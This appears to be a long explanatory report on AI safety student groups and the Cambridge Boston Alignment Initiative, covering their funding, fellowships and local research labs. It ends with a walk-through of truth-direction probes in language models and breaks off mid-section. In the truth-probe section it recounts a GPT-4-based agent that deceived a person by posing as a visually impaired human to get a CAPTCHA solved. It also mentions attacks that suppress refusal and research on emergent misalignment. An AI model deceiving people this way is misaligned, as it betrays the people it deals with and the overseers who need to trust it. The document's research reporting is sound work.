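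MAIA also counts 43 papers by members and alumni. That total can include research that alumni did at other institutions years after leaving. AISST (2024) counted more than 24 papers and policy reports by its members since that June, and described many of them. Some of the authors already had doctorates, and one was a postdoc whose contributions included three papers on MRI scans. AISST acknowledged that many members arrive already able to do research, so these totals reflect who belongs to the groups more than what the groups taught them.

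### Weekend workshops

The retreats of 2022 have become a regular series of joint workshops. According to a job advertisement by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, they take place in Essex, a town north of Boston, five times per academic year, with about 40 participants and 10 guests each. The initiative wants to hold eight workshops a year, which would raise the annual capacity from about 200 participants to 320, though some people presumably come more than once. MAIA and AISST describe the workshops as held once a semester, so either the series has grown or the students count only some of them.

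Many workshop participants come from outside Harvard and MIT. At the April 2025 workshop, the visiting student group CAIAC met people from Boston University and Georgia Tech, as well as the Harvard and MIT hosts. Besides attending talks and discussions, participants at past workshops have built a transformer from scratch and tried to reproduce the results of published papers.

A student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, edwardf8, visited the workshop in the spring of 2026 and wrote a long, fairly critical account of it, *Are we cooked?* (2026). On the way there, the student had made a list of opinions, including that AI companies exaggerate the race with China, mostly to escape regulation, and that nobody should drop out of college in the belief that the world will end within five years.

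On the first evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people, under various assumptions about how governments regulate it. The next day, people from the nonprofits METR, Redwood Research and Atlas Computing gave talks. David Bau of Northeastern was the only academic to speak that day. The student talked with people about AI safety from ten in the morning until five the next morning.

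Many of the people there thought that AI systems far more capable than humans might arrive within two to six years, and that AI might automate their own research even sooner. If they are right, a PhD takes too long, but the student wanted an academic career and was surprised by the resistance to it. Bau was milder, advising that a person gets to do a PhD only once and should wait until they have something they badly need to teach others. The student left still planning on graduate school, but thought it might be better to work at a company or a nonprofit first.

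The student's main complaint was that the field is too closed off from everyone else. People spent a lot of time on superintelligent AI and little on less capable systems that might also do enormous damage once they are used everywhere. The student also could not see why anyone who expected a catastrophe within four years would keep doing research instead of trying to persuade the public to demand regulation. Some others agreed that regulation would be good but apparently thought it unrealistic.

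This is one student's impression, and the student praised the mix of people and was glad to have gone. But the preference for work outside universities is consistent with the guest lists. Most of the institutions that do safety research in Boston are university groups, so a student who takes such advice will probably have to look for work in another city.

The account is also relevant to the founders' old worry about helping the companies that build powerful AI. The student arrived "very anti-company in general," and by the end of the first evening was wondering whether a job at OpenAI might be fine for someone with good intentions. Eric Gan of Redwood Research advised being critical of the companies but not of the people who work for them. An organizer might say the workshop corrected a prejudice, while someone who thinks the companies are the problem would say it weakened a healthy suspicion,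 and that this is how safety groups end up supplying the companies with staff.

### What Harvard undergraduates thought in 2024

In 2024 AISST released a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates. Almost 90% of them used generative AI, and for about a quarter it had begun to replace office hours and required reading. Half worried about their job prospects, and half thought AI would increase economic inequality. More than half wanted more classes on the future effects of AI.

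Forty percent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as urgent as pandemics and nuclear war. About as many expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost every way within 30 years. *No Fate But What We Make*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, gives the share concerned about extinction as half, but AISST's own summary also gives 40%. The blogger may have confused this figure with the results on jobs or inequality.

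The question about extinction closely follows a public statement by the Center for AI Safety that AISST quotes on its website. Students could agree that the risk should be a priority while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the 40% who agreed did not necessarily expect a disaster. The result does suggest that many more students shared the group's concern than joined it. AISST needed to persuade a few of those students to spend their careers on the subject more than it needed to convince Harvard that the subject was serious.

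A later survey at Harvard produced much higher numbers, but from a very different audience. In March 2026, people at a public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the same questions before and after. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 96% called AI existential risk a global priority, and their median estimate of its probability after the event was 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who dismissed the subject were unlikely to attend, so the result is weak evidence of whether opinion at Harvard had changed since 2024.

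### Criticism and replies

Much of the published criticism is about effective altruism (EA) at Harvard, and only some of it applies to the AI safety groups. Scott and Wall-Feng wrote that HAIST was not an EA organization. They added that many members of Harvard's undergraduate EA group worked with it and that it received money from EA funders. The two groups also shared some leaders. Nikola Jurković was president of the EA group in 2023 and deputy director of AISST a year later. Pollack had a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to organize the EA community at Harvard, and spent about $14,000 of it on HAIST with the funder's approval. The founders tried to attract people with other motives, so a student could join HAIST without caring about EA, but the two groups could not fairly be called independent. Since then, EA has moved closer to AI safety. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at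 the University of Pennsylvania, reported that preventing extinction from AI now gets more of the movement's effort than any other cause.

The spending bothered some students. EA organizers took students to Essex Woods, a venue that charged about $5,000 a night and also hosted the April 2025 AI safety workshop. Jōsh Mysoré, who had taken part in an EA fellowship, asked what was effective about paying for so much space, food and socializing. Trevor Levin, who helped lead Harvard's university-wide EA group and co-organized the HAIST and MAIA retreats in 2022, replied that some problems are shorter of people than of money, and that AI safety is an extreme case. At that price, a workshop for 50 people would cost $100 a head per night before food and travel, which is not extravagant for a conference. Whether the workshop is worth the money depends on how many participants change careers because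 of it.

Levin's methods have also raised the concern that the retreats put pressure on people. He had published advice for EA retreats that recommended plenty of one-on-one conversations, a structured emotional exercise, and some fairly charismatic people who were already committed. He denied that this was manipulation, saying that a retreat gives people time to act on values they already hold. That may well be true of most who attend, but a weekend in the woods with people who mostly agree is a poor place to hear arguments against those values. After the 2026 workshop, the Carnegie Mellon student felt strangely alone for several days, and learned that others had felt the same after their own workshops.

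Students also described pressure over what to study. Mysoré loved poetry but planned to major in computer science and linguistics, because he did not think poetry would do people enough good. Another student knew a member of the EA group who disliked computer science but stuck with it for similar reasons. Neither example involves HAIST directly, but a group that selects people by the career they are considering probably has some of the same effect. Fear can add to the pressure. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reported that one MIT student had left because she thought AI might kill her before she could graduate, but did not connect her decision with MAIA.

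The groups' recruiting methods may also have made their membership less varied. Leaders of the EA group told Scott and Wall-Feng that more men than women applied to its fellowships. Will Nickols, who helped run one of the fellowships, suspected that this was because men heard about it from male friends. HAIST and MAIA deliberately recruited through friends and problem-set groups in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and considered this one of their most successful methods. They may well have the same imbalance, though neither group has published figures. The policy fellowship probably helps, because it draws on schools with a different mix of students.

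Other critics think the whole subject is too narrow. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's team on AI ethics, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked." She and others argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as mortgage software that discriminates by race. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that such harm also deserves a strong response, and that it has the same cause as the larger risks, because in both cases the system does not do what its makers intended. He said his organization concentrated on the speculative risks because others neglected them. His argument about a common cause does not fit every example. A lender may be content with software that discriminates, and then aligning it better with the lender's wishes would not help the borrower.

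Paul Edwards, who taught a class on human extinction at Stanford, raised a different objection in the same Anchorage Daily News article. He thought students were learning from online forums where sympathetic readers took the place of expert reviewers, and that academia was being left out. This fairly described some of the early reading at Harvard, which included forum posts, but it is less true of AISST now. Its members have presented papers at major machine learning conferences, where reviewers from outside AI safety judge the work, and several Harvard professors have spoken to the group.

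## The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Four organizers founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) at the end of 2022, just after the semester in which HAIST and MAIA grew from about 15 people into two large groups. They were Xander Davies, who had co-founded HAIST; Trevor Levin, who had helped organize the groups' retreats; Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who was still CBAI's president in 2024; and someone listed in the announcement only as Alexandra.

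The founders of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative believed that undergraduates and graduate students could quickly start doing useful work on the risks of AI, and that Boston was an especially important place to help them. In their founding announcement, they listed things the area could improve, starting with office space and ending with internships and jobs. They immediately advertised full-time posts for generalists, who might become a co-director, a technical director or an operations associate, depending on their strengths.

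Only the last item on the founders' list is about jobs. CBAI has since funded all the other items, and most of the jobs it has created are for people who run its programs.

By 2024 the remaining founders were overseeing CBAI more than running it. Grantable lists Jeyapragasan, Levin and Sam Marks, who had adapted the introductory fellowship for Boston, as each working one hour a week without pay. A full-time treasurer received $38,440 before leaving in June, and a successor worked five hours a week.

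### Services for the students

CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of AISST (formerly HAIST) and MAIA. Student organizers graduate every few years, so having a permanent office that manages the money and the lease probably makes it easier for the groups to continue when they leave.

CBAI and the groups also share people. In *mentorship*, Verdun lists work as a research manager at CBAI, as head of technical development at AISST, and as an instructor at MAIA, teaching ARENA, a technical course developed in London. A student could therefore have the same teacher in an MIT club and later in a paid fellowship in Harvard Square, which makes it hard to say which of the three organizations trained that student.

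### Bootcamps

CBAI's first program of its own was a machine learning bootcamp in the winter of 2022–23. It was based on MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, whose curriculum came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for bootcamps that would teach machine learning to people who wanted to work on alignment. The grants were also meant to support a student research program at Harvard and MIT.

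The bootcamps addressed a lack of practical experience that the student groups had just encountered among their students. The groups' introductory fellowship consisted of reading and discussion, and almost none of the students in that autumn's research program had done research before. A student can understand an argument about deceptive AI systems without being able to train even a small model, and a mentor with an hour or two a week does not have time to teach programming.

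CBAI did some of its training in the Bay Area from the beginning, holding one of the bootcamps in Berkeley. It also ran multi-day workshops, funded by three grants totaling $183,170, for leaders of university AI groups in Boston and elsewhere.

CBAI later added cybersecurity training. In December 2024, it received $42,807 for a bootcamp of several weeks for students interested in AI safety, according to Good Ventures. Security skills are useful for protecting AI models from theft, among other things.

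### Who has paid for it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended at least 13 grants to CBAI, worth $3,872,495. Five of the grants in the table below, the largest or best known, were for student groups, outreach and a 2024 organizers' workshop, and total $2,798,211. Some announcements are undated, so their dates in the table were narrowed down from references to earlier grants and from tax filings collected in Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*.

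| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Bootcamps and a student research program | Longterm Wiki |
| 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
| After August 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
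| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Longterm Wiki |
| Paid in 2024 | $151,678 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Grantable |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Good Ventures |
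| May 2025 | $350,000 | First summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |
| No date given | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the student groups | Open Philanthropy |

About 64% of the money, or $2,484,148, was specifically for the two student groups or for Harvard students. The real share is higher, because part of the $387,741 was also for the groups. The research fellowship that CBAI now advertises most got 9%. Members of AISST also ran the three-day conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and invited researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers.

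The grant for MAIA's office came in December 2023, ten months after the organizers had hoped to open it. MAIA may have opened the office earlier with other money. The funder eventually paid for an office at each university, which addressed the first item on the founders' list.

### One donor under three names

Grantable lists nine grants to CBAI, totaling $3,527,084, from three funders' filings for 2023 and 2024. The largest funder appears to be the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $2,399,420. The other two are Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. A reader could easily conclude that CBAI had three independent supporters and that this $3.5 million was in addition to the grants in the table.

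The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, almost certainly made its two payments to CBAI on Open Philanthropy's advice, because the amounts match grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. In 2023 the foundation gave $550,000, the same as the grant for Harvard students. In 2024 it gave $1,849,420 for a purpose described only as "Sciences." That is exactly the sum of three grants: $1,170,000 for both student groups, $612,470 for MAIA and $66,950 for an organizers' workshop.

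Five entries in the filings, totaling $937,766, do not exactly match the amount of any announced grant. They include $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp and $173,400 for alignment bootcamps. Some are probably grants in the table with changed amounts, and others may be additional grants. According to these records, which end in May 2025, CBAI therefore received or was promised between about $3.9 million and $4.8 million.

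CBAI's revenue for 2023 and 2024 was $3,466,171, slightly less than the three funders say they paid it. The difference could come from accounting years that start at different times. These figures leave hardly any room for other donors. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding student groups or work in Boston, CBAI, AISST and MAIA would all be short of money at once.

### Revenue, spending and savings

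Grantable gives these totals from CBAI's tax filings:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,497,763 | $1,968,408 |
| Expenses | $1,128,480 | $1,106,851 |
| Total assets | $374,343 | $1,361,474 |

These figures are secondhand. Grantable attributes them to the tax form for private foundations, but its page on the *Summer Research Fellowship* describes CBAI as a public charity, so Grantable may have misnamed the form. The revenue figures fit the funders' own filings well enough to be credible.

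CBAI spent about the same amount in both years, but its revenue in 2024 was $861,557 more than its expenses. The $1,170,000 for the student groups' operating costs came in October, so most of it must have been for later years, and the surplus was not necessarily spare money. At the 2024 rate of spending, CBAI's year-end assets would have lasted about 15 months, but much of that money was already committed to the students.

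Fiscal sponsors of this kind usually handle the money of the groups they sponsor as part of their own. If CBAI does this, the expenses also include the costs of AISST and MAIA, and CBAI's own programs cost well under $1.1 million a year before it turned to research fellowships.

### Research fellowships

In the summer of 2025, CBAI started paying people to do research full time. By then, hundreds of people had read about AI safety through the student groups, and a temporary research placement was an obvious next step for some of them. Open Philanthropy funded the first fellowship through a request for proposals to increase the number of people able to work on the risks of advanced AI.

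CBAI had announced three rounds by the spring of 2026.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | ten weeks | nine weeks |
| Fellows | up to 15 | up to 15 | 30 |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Housing | provided, or up to $2,500 a month | provided | provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
| Computing | provided, no amount given | up to $10,000 each | up to $10,000 each |
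| Longest extension | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The terms for the first round come from an announcement that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) circulated in 2025. Those for the third come from Ogar (2026), *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, except for the number of fellows. That figure, 30, comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, an entry in a directory of events. No other source confirms it, although CBAI said in its job advertisements that it was enlarging its cohorts.

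The fellowship's weekly stipend rose from $800 in the spring of 2026 to about $1,110 that summer. For a 40-hour week, that is an increase from $20 to almost $28 an hour, plus housing and two meals a day. Many software internships pay more, so the fellowship would better suit people who already want to do this research than people who are comparing salaries.

Applicants for the summer of 2026 could choose among four tracks. The technical AI safety track included interpretability and formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The AI governance track covered how governments and institutions should manage the technology. The technical governance track covered subjects such as testing models and tracking the computing power used to train them. Fellows on the economics track could study how advanced AI might affect growth, wages and competition.

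Each applicant filled in a general form and had a 15-minute interview with CBAI. Some mentors then set a question or a test task, and applicants for technical projects had their code checked. The last step was an interview with the mentor. The process selects people whom a particular researcher wants to work with, so applicants already interested in that researcher's subject have a clear advantage.

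CBAI accepted undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and recent graduates, and it could provide housing for people from other parts of the United States. It could not sponsor visas, so people living abroad generally could not take part. Foreign students at American universities could join if they had permission to work during or after their studies. Most fellows were therefore probably already in the United States.

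According to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, one of the first cohort's papers was a spotlight, chosen as one of the best submissions, at an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. CBAI was recruiting when it publicized the papers and had no reason to mention the projects that failed. The papers do show that a fellow could finish publishable work, at least with an extension or a good start before arriving.

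### How many mentors are in Boston

CBAI's announcements list the mentors' institutions but not how many mentors are at each one or where they live. The shares of mentors who are in Boston and who work remotely are therefore unknown, though the lists of institutions give a rough idea.

- In the summer of 2025, three of the ten institutions were universities in Greater Boston: Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. The others included Redwood Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.
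- For the spring of 2026, two of six were local, Harvard and MIT. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, were among the rest.
- For the summer of 2026, four of seven were local. Ogar lists MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and "Boston," presumably Boston University, together with the Institute for Progress, AVERI and RAND.

Boston's share of the institutions went from 30% to 33% to 57%. The increase is not strong evidence of a trend. CBAI introduced the later lists as examples, and it may have put local universities first because they are famous. The percentages also count institutions rather than mentors, and one university could supply ten mentors while a think tank supplied one. Some of the companies and institutes have staff in several cities, so a mentor from Anthropic could work in the Boston area.

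In the spring of 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) told fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to work in the mentor's lab at least one day a week. The rule was limited to those fellows, so CBAI clearly expected some mentors to be elsewhere.

Remote mentoring is practical because it takes little time. Each fellow got one or two hours a week with a mentor, or 9 to 18 hours over the summer, and a researcher in Berkeley or London can provide that by video call. More people can therefore train in Boston than its own senior researchers could supervise, but fellows who get on well with a distant mentor will make some of their best professional contacts in another city.

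### Research managers

For the rest of the week, fellows depended on research managers employed by CBAI. In the spring of 2026, CBAI had one manager for technical projects and one for governance. They gave fellows feedback, kept projects on schedule and found people or equipment that could help. With the maximum of 15 fellows, each manager would have had seven or eight.

According to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI)'s *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a manager spent 70% of their time on research management and the rest on running the program. The job paid $100,000 to $145,000 a year. CBAI needed people who could judge work on interpretability or AI policy, and such people could usually get research jobs elsewhere.

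The arrangement makes sense for beginners. A fellow stuck on a bug for three days loses 7% of a nine-week program, and a mentor who is available on Thursdays may not hear about it in time to help. But a manager with seven projects cannot be an expert in all of them. How well the system works probably depends a lot on whether the mentor has chosen a small enough project.

### What the summer of 2026 cost

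Thirty stipends of $10,000 cost $300,000, and computing could add at most another $300,000, for a maximum of $600,000. The actual amount was probably lower, because a fellow writing about export controls has little use for $10,000 of computing.

A fuller estimate requires assumptions about housing, meals and staff. If every fellow needed housing at the $2,500 a month that CBAI offered in 2025, housing would cost roughly $150,000. Lunch and dinner at $30 a day would add about $40,000. Two research managers at $100,000 a year each would cost another $35,000 for nine weeks, and four would cost $70,000.

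With two managers, the total is about $825,000, or $27,500 per fellow. That total is three quarters of CBAI's entire spending in 2024. The per-fellow figure is not far above that of the first summer's grant, which came to $23,333 for each of 15 fellows, so the estimate is at least plausible.

Extensions could add a great deal to the program's cost. CBAI has not published the stipend it pays during extensions, but if half of the 30 fellows stayed for the full six months at the summer's weekly rate, their stipends alone would cost about $433,000, more than all the stipends for the original nine weeks.

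For $825,000, CBAI could instead have employed about five researchers for a year at $145,000 each, plus benefits, which would have slightly increased the number of safety research jobs in Boston. Whether that would have been better depends on what the fellows do later. If five of the 30 go on to long careers in AI safety that they would not otherwise have had, the fellowship looks like good value. If nearly all of them would have entered the field without it, the five researchers would probably have produced more. Funders who want to enlarge the field understandably prefer the fellowship.

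### The 2026 expansion

CBAI described 2026 as a year of rapid growth, with more rounds of the fellowship, larger cohorts and more staff. The most novel part was a separate fellowship in "AIxBio," the overlap between AI and biosecurity, which includes the question of whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon.

*Program Lead, AIxBio*, a job advertisement from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), describes a founding organizer who would run the AIxBio program. This person would recruit mentors, manage the research managers and work out how to measure results for fellows. Another copy of the advertisement names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving as partners. The organizer was also meant to make CBAI better known among biosecurity researchers in Cambridge. Of all CBAI's programs, this one has the strongest reason to be in Cambridge, because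 the city has so many biologists.

On June 4, 2026, the job site Jobera listed seven open posts at CBAI, all in person.

| Post | Pay | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Research Manager, AI Safety | $100,000–$145,000 | Guiding fellows' research |
| Research Manager, AIxBio | $100,000–$115,000 | Guiding fellows' research |
| Research Manager, AIxBio (part-time) | from $60 an hour | Guiding fellows' research |
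| Research Program Associate, AI Safety | $100,000–$125,000 | Improving how the fellowship works |
| Program Lead, AIxBio | $110,000–$130,000 | Starting and running the new fellowship |
| Workshops and Events Lead | $80,000–$100,000 | Organizing workshops and events |
| Fellowship Operations Associate | $70,000–$90,000 | Running the fellowship day to day |

The pay figure for the first post comes from CBAI's advertisement because Jobera doesn't list one. Built In Boston lists 17 employees at CBAI, but it also wrongly gives the founding year as 1974, so the staff count may be wrong too.

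The summer fellowship was due to end on August 10. Fellows with the longest extension could continue until February 2027. It is not clear whether CBAI has filled the seven posts or started the biosecurity fellowship since then.

### Are these research jobs?

Three of the seven posts are for research managers, and the other four are for people who design, run or organize programs. None is mainly for someone to do their own research. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, for example, would design the structures that help fellows do research.

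It is hard to say whether CBAI's managers have research jobs. They need research skills, they discuss experiments all day, and some may end up as co-authors. A professor with a large group may spend no more time on her own work than they do, and she is still considered a researcher. But she usually decides what the group studies and can pursue a question for ten years, while CBAI's managers help with projects that fellows and outside mentors have chosen, most of which end after a few months. It seems best to count the managers separately, as people with lasting jobs in AI safety who support research by others. The part-time post is for researchers, postdocs and professionals who have other commitments, so whoever takes it may already be counted under another employer.

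CBAI calls itself a "nonprofit research organization" and says that it produces original research. Its tax filing also states that its purpose is primarily to conduct research. This is reasonable if the papers written by its fellows, who stay only temporarily, count as CBAI's own. In the summer of 2026, CBAI could have had 30 people doing safety research in Harvard Square, but the jobs it advertised suggest that it employed few or no permanent researchers.

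## Research groups at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern

CBAI's local mentors come from universities, where professors can hire people for years instead of weeks. The research groups at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern overlap a good deal. David Bau, who runs the Northeastern group, studied mathematics at Harvard, earned his doctorate at MIT and was a postdoc at Harvard before becoming a professor at Northeastern in 2022, according to his CV.

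### MIT

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Hadfield-Menell thinks an aligned system has to serve society's goals and values as well as its users'. This makes alignment harder, because a system can give each user what that person wants and still do damage, as a recommendation algorithm that keeps everyone watching might. The group works on recommendation, incentives, policy and how AI systems can learn what people value. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave Hadfield-Menell an early-career fellowship in 2022, according to its *Fellows Community*.

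The Algorithmic Alignment Group's recent output depended heavily on one student, Stephen Casper, who is an author of 11 of the 14 papers its *Research* page lists for 2024 and 2025. The papers cover how to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, how to test whether the removal worked, and how companies' choices affect the abuse of deepfake videos. Casper has since finished his PhD and become a professor at Harvard. He may well continue writing papers with his former adviser, but the group will need other students to publish as much.

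Max Tegmark, FLI's president, leads a second MIT group. He co-wrote a paper, described below, on whether language models represent the difference between true and false statements.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative compiles databases about the risks of AI and what governments and companies are doing about them. It is part of MIT FutureTech, which studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, and FutureTech's director, Neil Thompson, supervises it. Its *About Us* page lists a core team of eight. Three of them also have posts at the University of Queensland in Australia, so the team in Cambridge is probably smaller.

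### Harvard

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas lead the Insight + Interaction Lab. Bau was a postdoc with Wattenberg in 2021–22, and the three have continued to publish together. In a well-known 2023 paper, they and their co-authors trained a small language model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. Naomi Bashkansky, the chess player who belonged to AISST, co-wrote a 2024 paper with them on how chatbots drift away from their instructions during a conversation.

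Another AISST member, Oam Patel, contributed to research on what chatbots represent about their users. According to AISST, the researchers found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers set the class estimate to low without changing the conversation, the model was more likely to recommend cheap flights. A user who reads only the answer cannot tell that the estimate affected it.

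Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, taught a graduate course on AI safety in the autumn of 2025 while working for OpenAI. A professor in that position can tell students about problems in training the largest models that most academics never see, but his employer has an interest in how people think about those problems. Bau's CV, by contrast, lists no job at a company since he left Google in 2015.

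Harvard's most recent addition is Stephen Casper, who mainly studies how to break and repair AI safeguards. He is an assistant professor of public policy at the Kennedy School and is affiliated with the engineering school, according to *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, a profile by MATS, a program that matches junior safety researchers with mentors. He did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute before moving to Harvard.

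### Northeastern

Before his PhD, Bau worked for two decades as a software engineer, mostly at Microsoft and Google. He has used that experience in his interpretability lab to build research tools for others as well as run experiments.

Some of the lab's research is clearly about safety. In 2025 its members and outside colleagues published *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. If a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, an attack that suppresses refusal may leave the representation of harmfulness intact, and a monitor could still read it. A 2026 manuscript is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general.

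Other papers from the lab are about protein folding, or about teaching an image generator an art style from a few examples. The same methods are often useful for both safety research and other work, so it is hard to say how many of Bau's students are AI safety researchers. The count might range from a third of them to all of them, depending on how strictly the term is defined.

Bau is also the professor most visible to the student groups. His CV lists five talks at their workshops in Essex between March 2023 and November 2025, plus one each at HAIST and CBAI.

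### A direction for truth

A language model may produce a false sentence because it lacks the relevant fact, or despite having it. In a case OpenAI documented, an agent based on GPT-4 wrote in its private notes that it should make up an excuse, then claimed to be a human with poor eyesight to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Researchers cannot count on finding such notes, so it would be useful to tell from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true.

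In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Tegmark looked for a simple way to do this. Marks was then a postdoc with Bau, and had adapted the student groups' introductory fellowship the year before. Other researchers had already trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input and predict whether a statement is true. Some of those probes failed on sentences containing the word "not," which suggested that they were detecting something other than truth.

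Marks and Tegmark used simple statements that Meta's LLaMA-2 models almost certainly had the information to classify as true or false. These included statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]," comparisons of two numbers, translations of Spanish words, and the negations of many of these.

A model computes activations for every word at every layer, so Marks and Tegmark first had to find out which ones to probe. They gave the model a prompt that ended by asking whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. Then they replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far each swap moved the answer toward "TRUE." Swaps mattered at the city's name, around the period at the end of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was forming its answer. They took the activations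 around the period to be a summary of the whole statement and put their probe there.

The probe itself is very simple. Take the average activation over the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the average over the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify a new statement with activation x, measured from the average of all the data, multiply the two vectors together and turn the result into a number between 0 and 1:

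p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Real activations have thousands of components, but this example uses two. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so θ is their difference, (3, 1), and the average of all four is (2.5, 1.5). A new statement at (4, 1) differs from that average by (1.5, −0.5). Its score is 3 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 4, and σ(4) is 0.98, so the probe classifies it as true. A statement at (1.5, 1) scores −3.5, which gives 0.03, or almost certainly false. Adding θ to this second statement moves it to (4.5, 2) and raises the probe's output above 0.99.

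The usual method, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If an unrelated feature partly overlaps with truth, the boundary tilts to compensate, and the resulting direction no longer points along truth. The difference between the two classes' averages does not tilt in this way. When new statements are of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which restores the better boundary for classification without changing θ.

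In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every type of probe tested was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations after training only on comparisons of numbers. The two sets have almost nothing in common except that some statements are true and others false. Since all the types did this well, accuracy gave no reason to prefer the one based on the difference of averages.

### Testing whether the model uses it

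An accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction, θ, to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then asked the model whether the statements were true. They measured how much of the normal gap between true and false statements this closed. For example, the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE" might normally be −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If adding θ raises the figure for false statements to +0.56, the effect is (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

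These scores are for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, and tested on Spanish translations. The third method, contrast-consistent search, trains on pairs of opposite statements without labels showing which is true.

| Probe | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
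| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Across all the true/false training sets, the difference of averages had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in the 70-billion-parameter model, in the direction from true to false. The gap in the smaller model is striking because the three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

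A control experiment by Marks and Tegmark complicates this interpretation. They made a probe from text that was neither true nor false, using the difference between likely and unlikely endings. It classified truth poorly overall, and did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet in the smaller model, its direction scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true, close to the 0.77 for a probe trained on statements about cities. The test used Spanish translations, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that the score was high because true translations are also much more probable as text (the correlation is 0.95). That may be right, but it would mean that the Spanish statements were not the best choice for testing whether a direction represents truth, and that the causal scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

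The statements were also uncontroversial, so the probe might have detected whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which is concerned with cases where a system has information that most people lack. The experiments also did not catch a model lying. The model read statements that people had written, and this is easier to study than a system with a reason to deceive.

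*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later offered a possible explanation for why such a direction exists. The researchers, who work in New York, built a toy language model with a single layer. In its training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks whether the preceding text is true or false can better predict the next words. The toy model memorized individual facts within a few steps and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models, though they present this mechanism as one way the encoding can arise.

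### Experiments on a model somewhere else

Repeating the truth experiment requires access to a model's activations, which is expensive for a large model. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), so a lab would need 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each just to load it.

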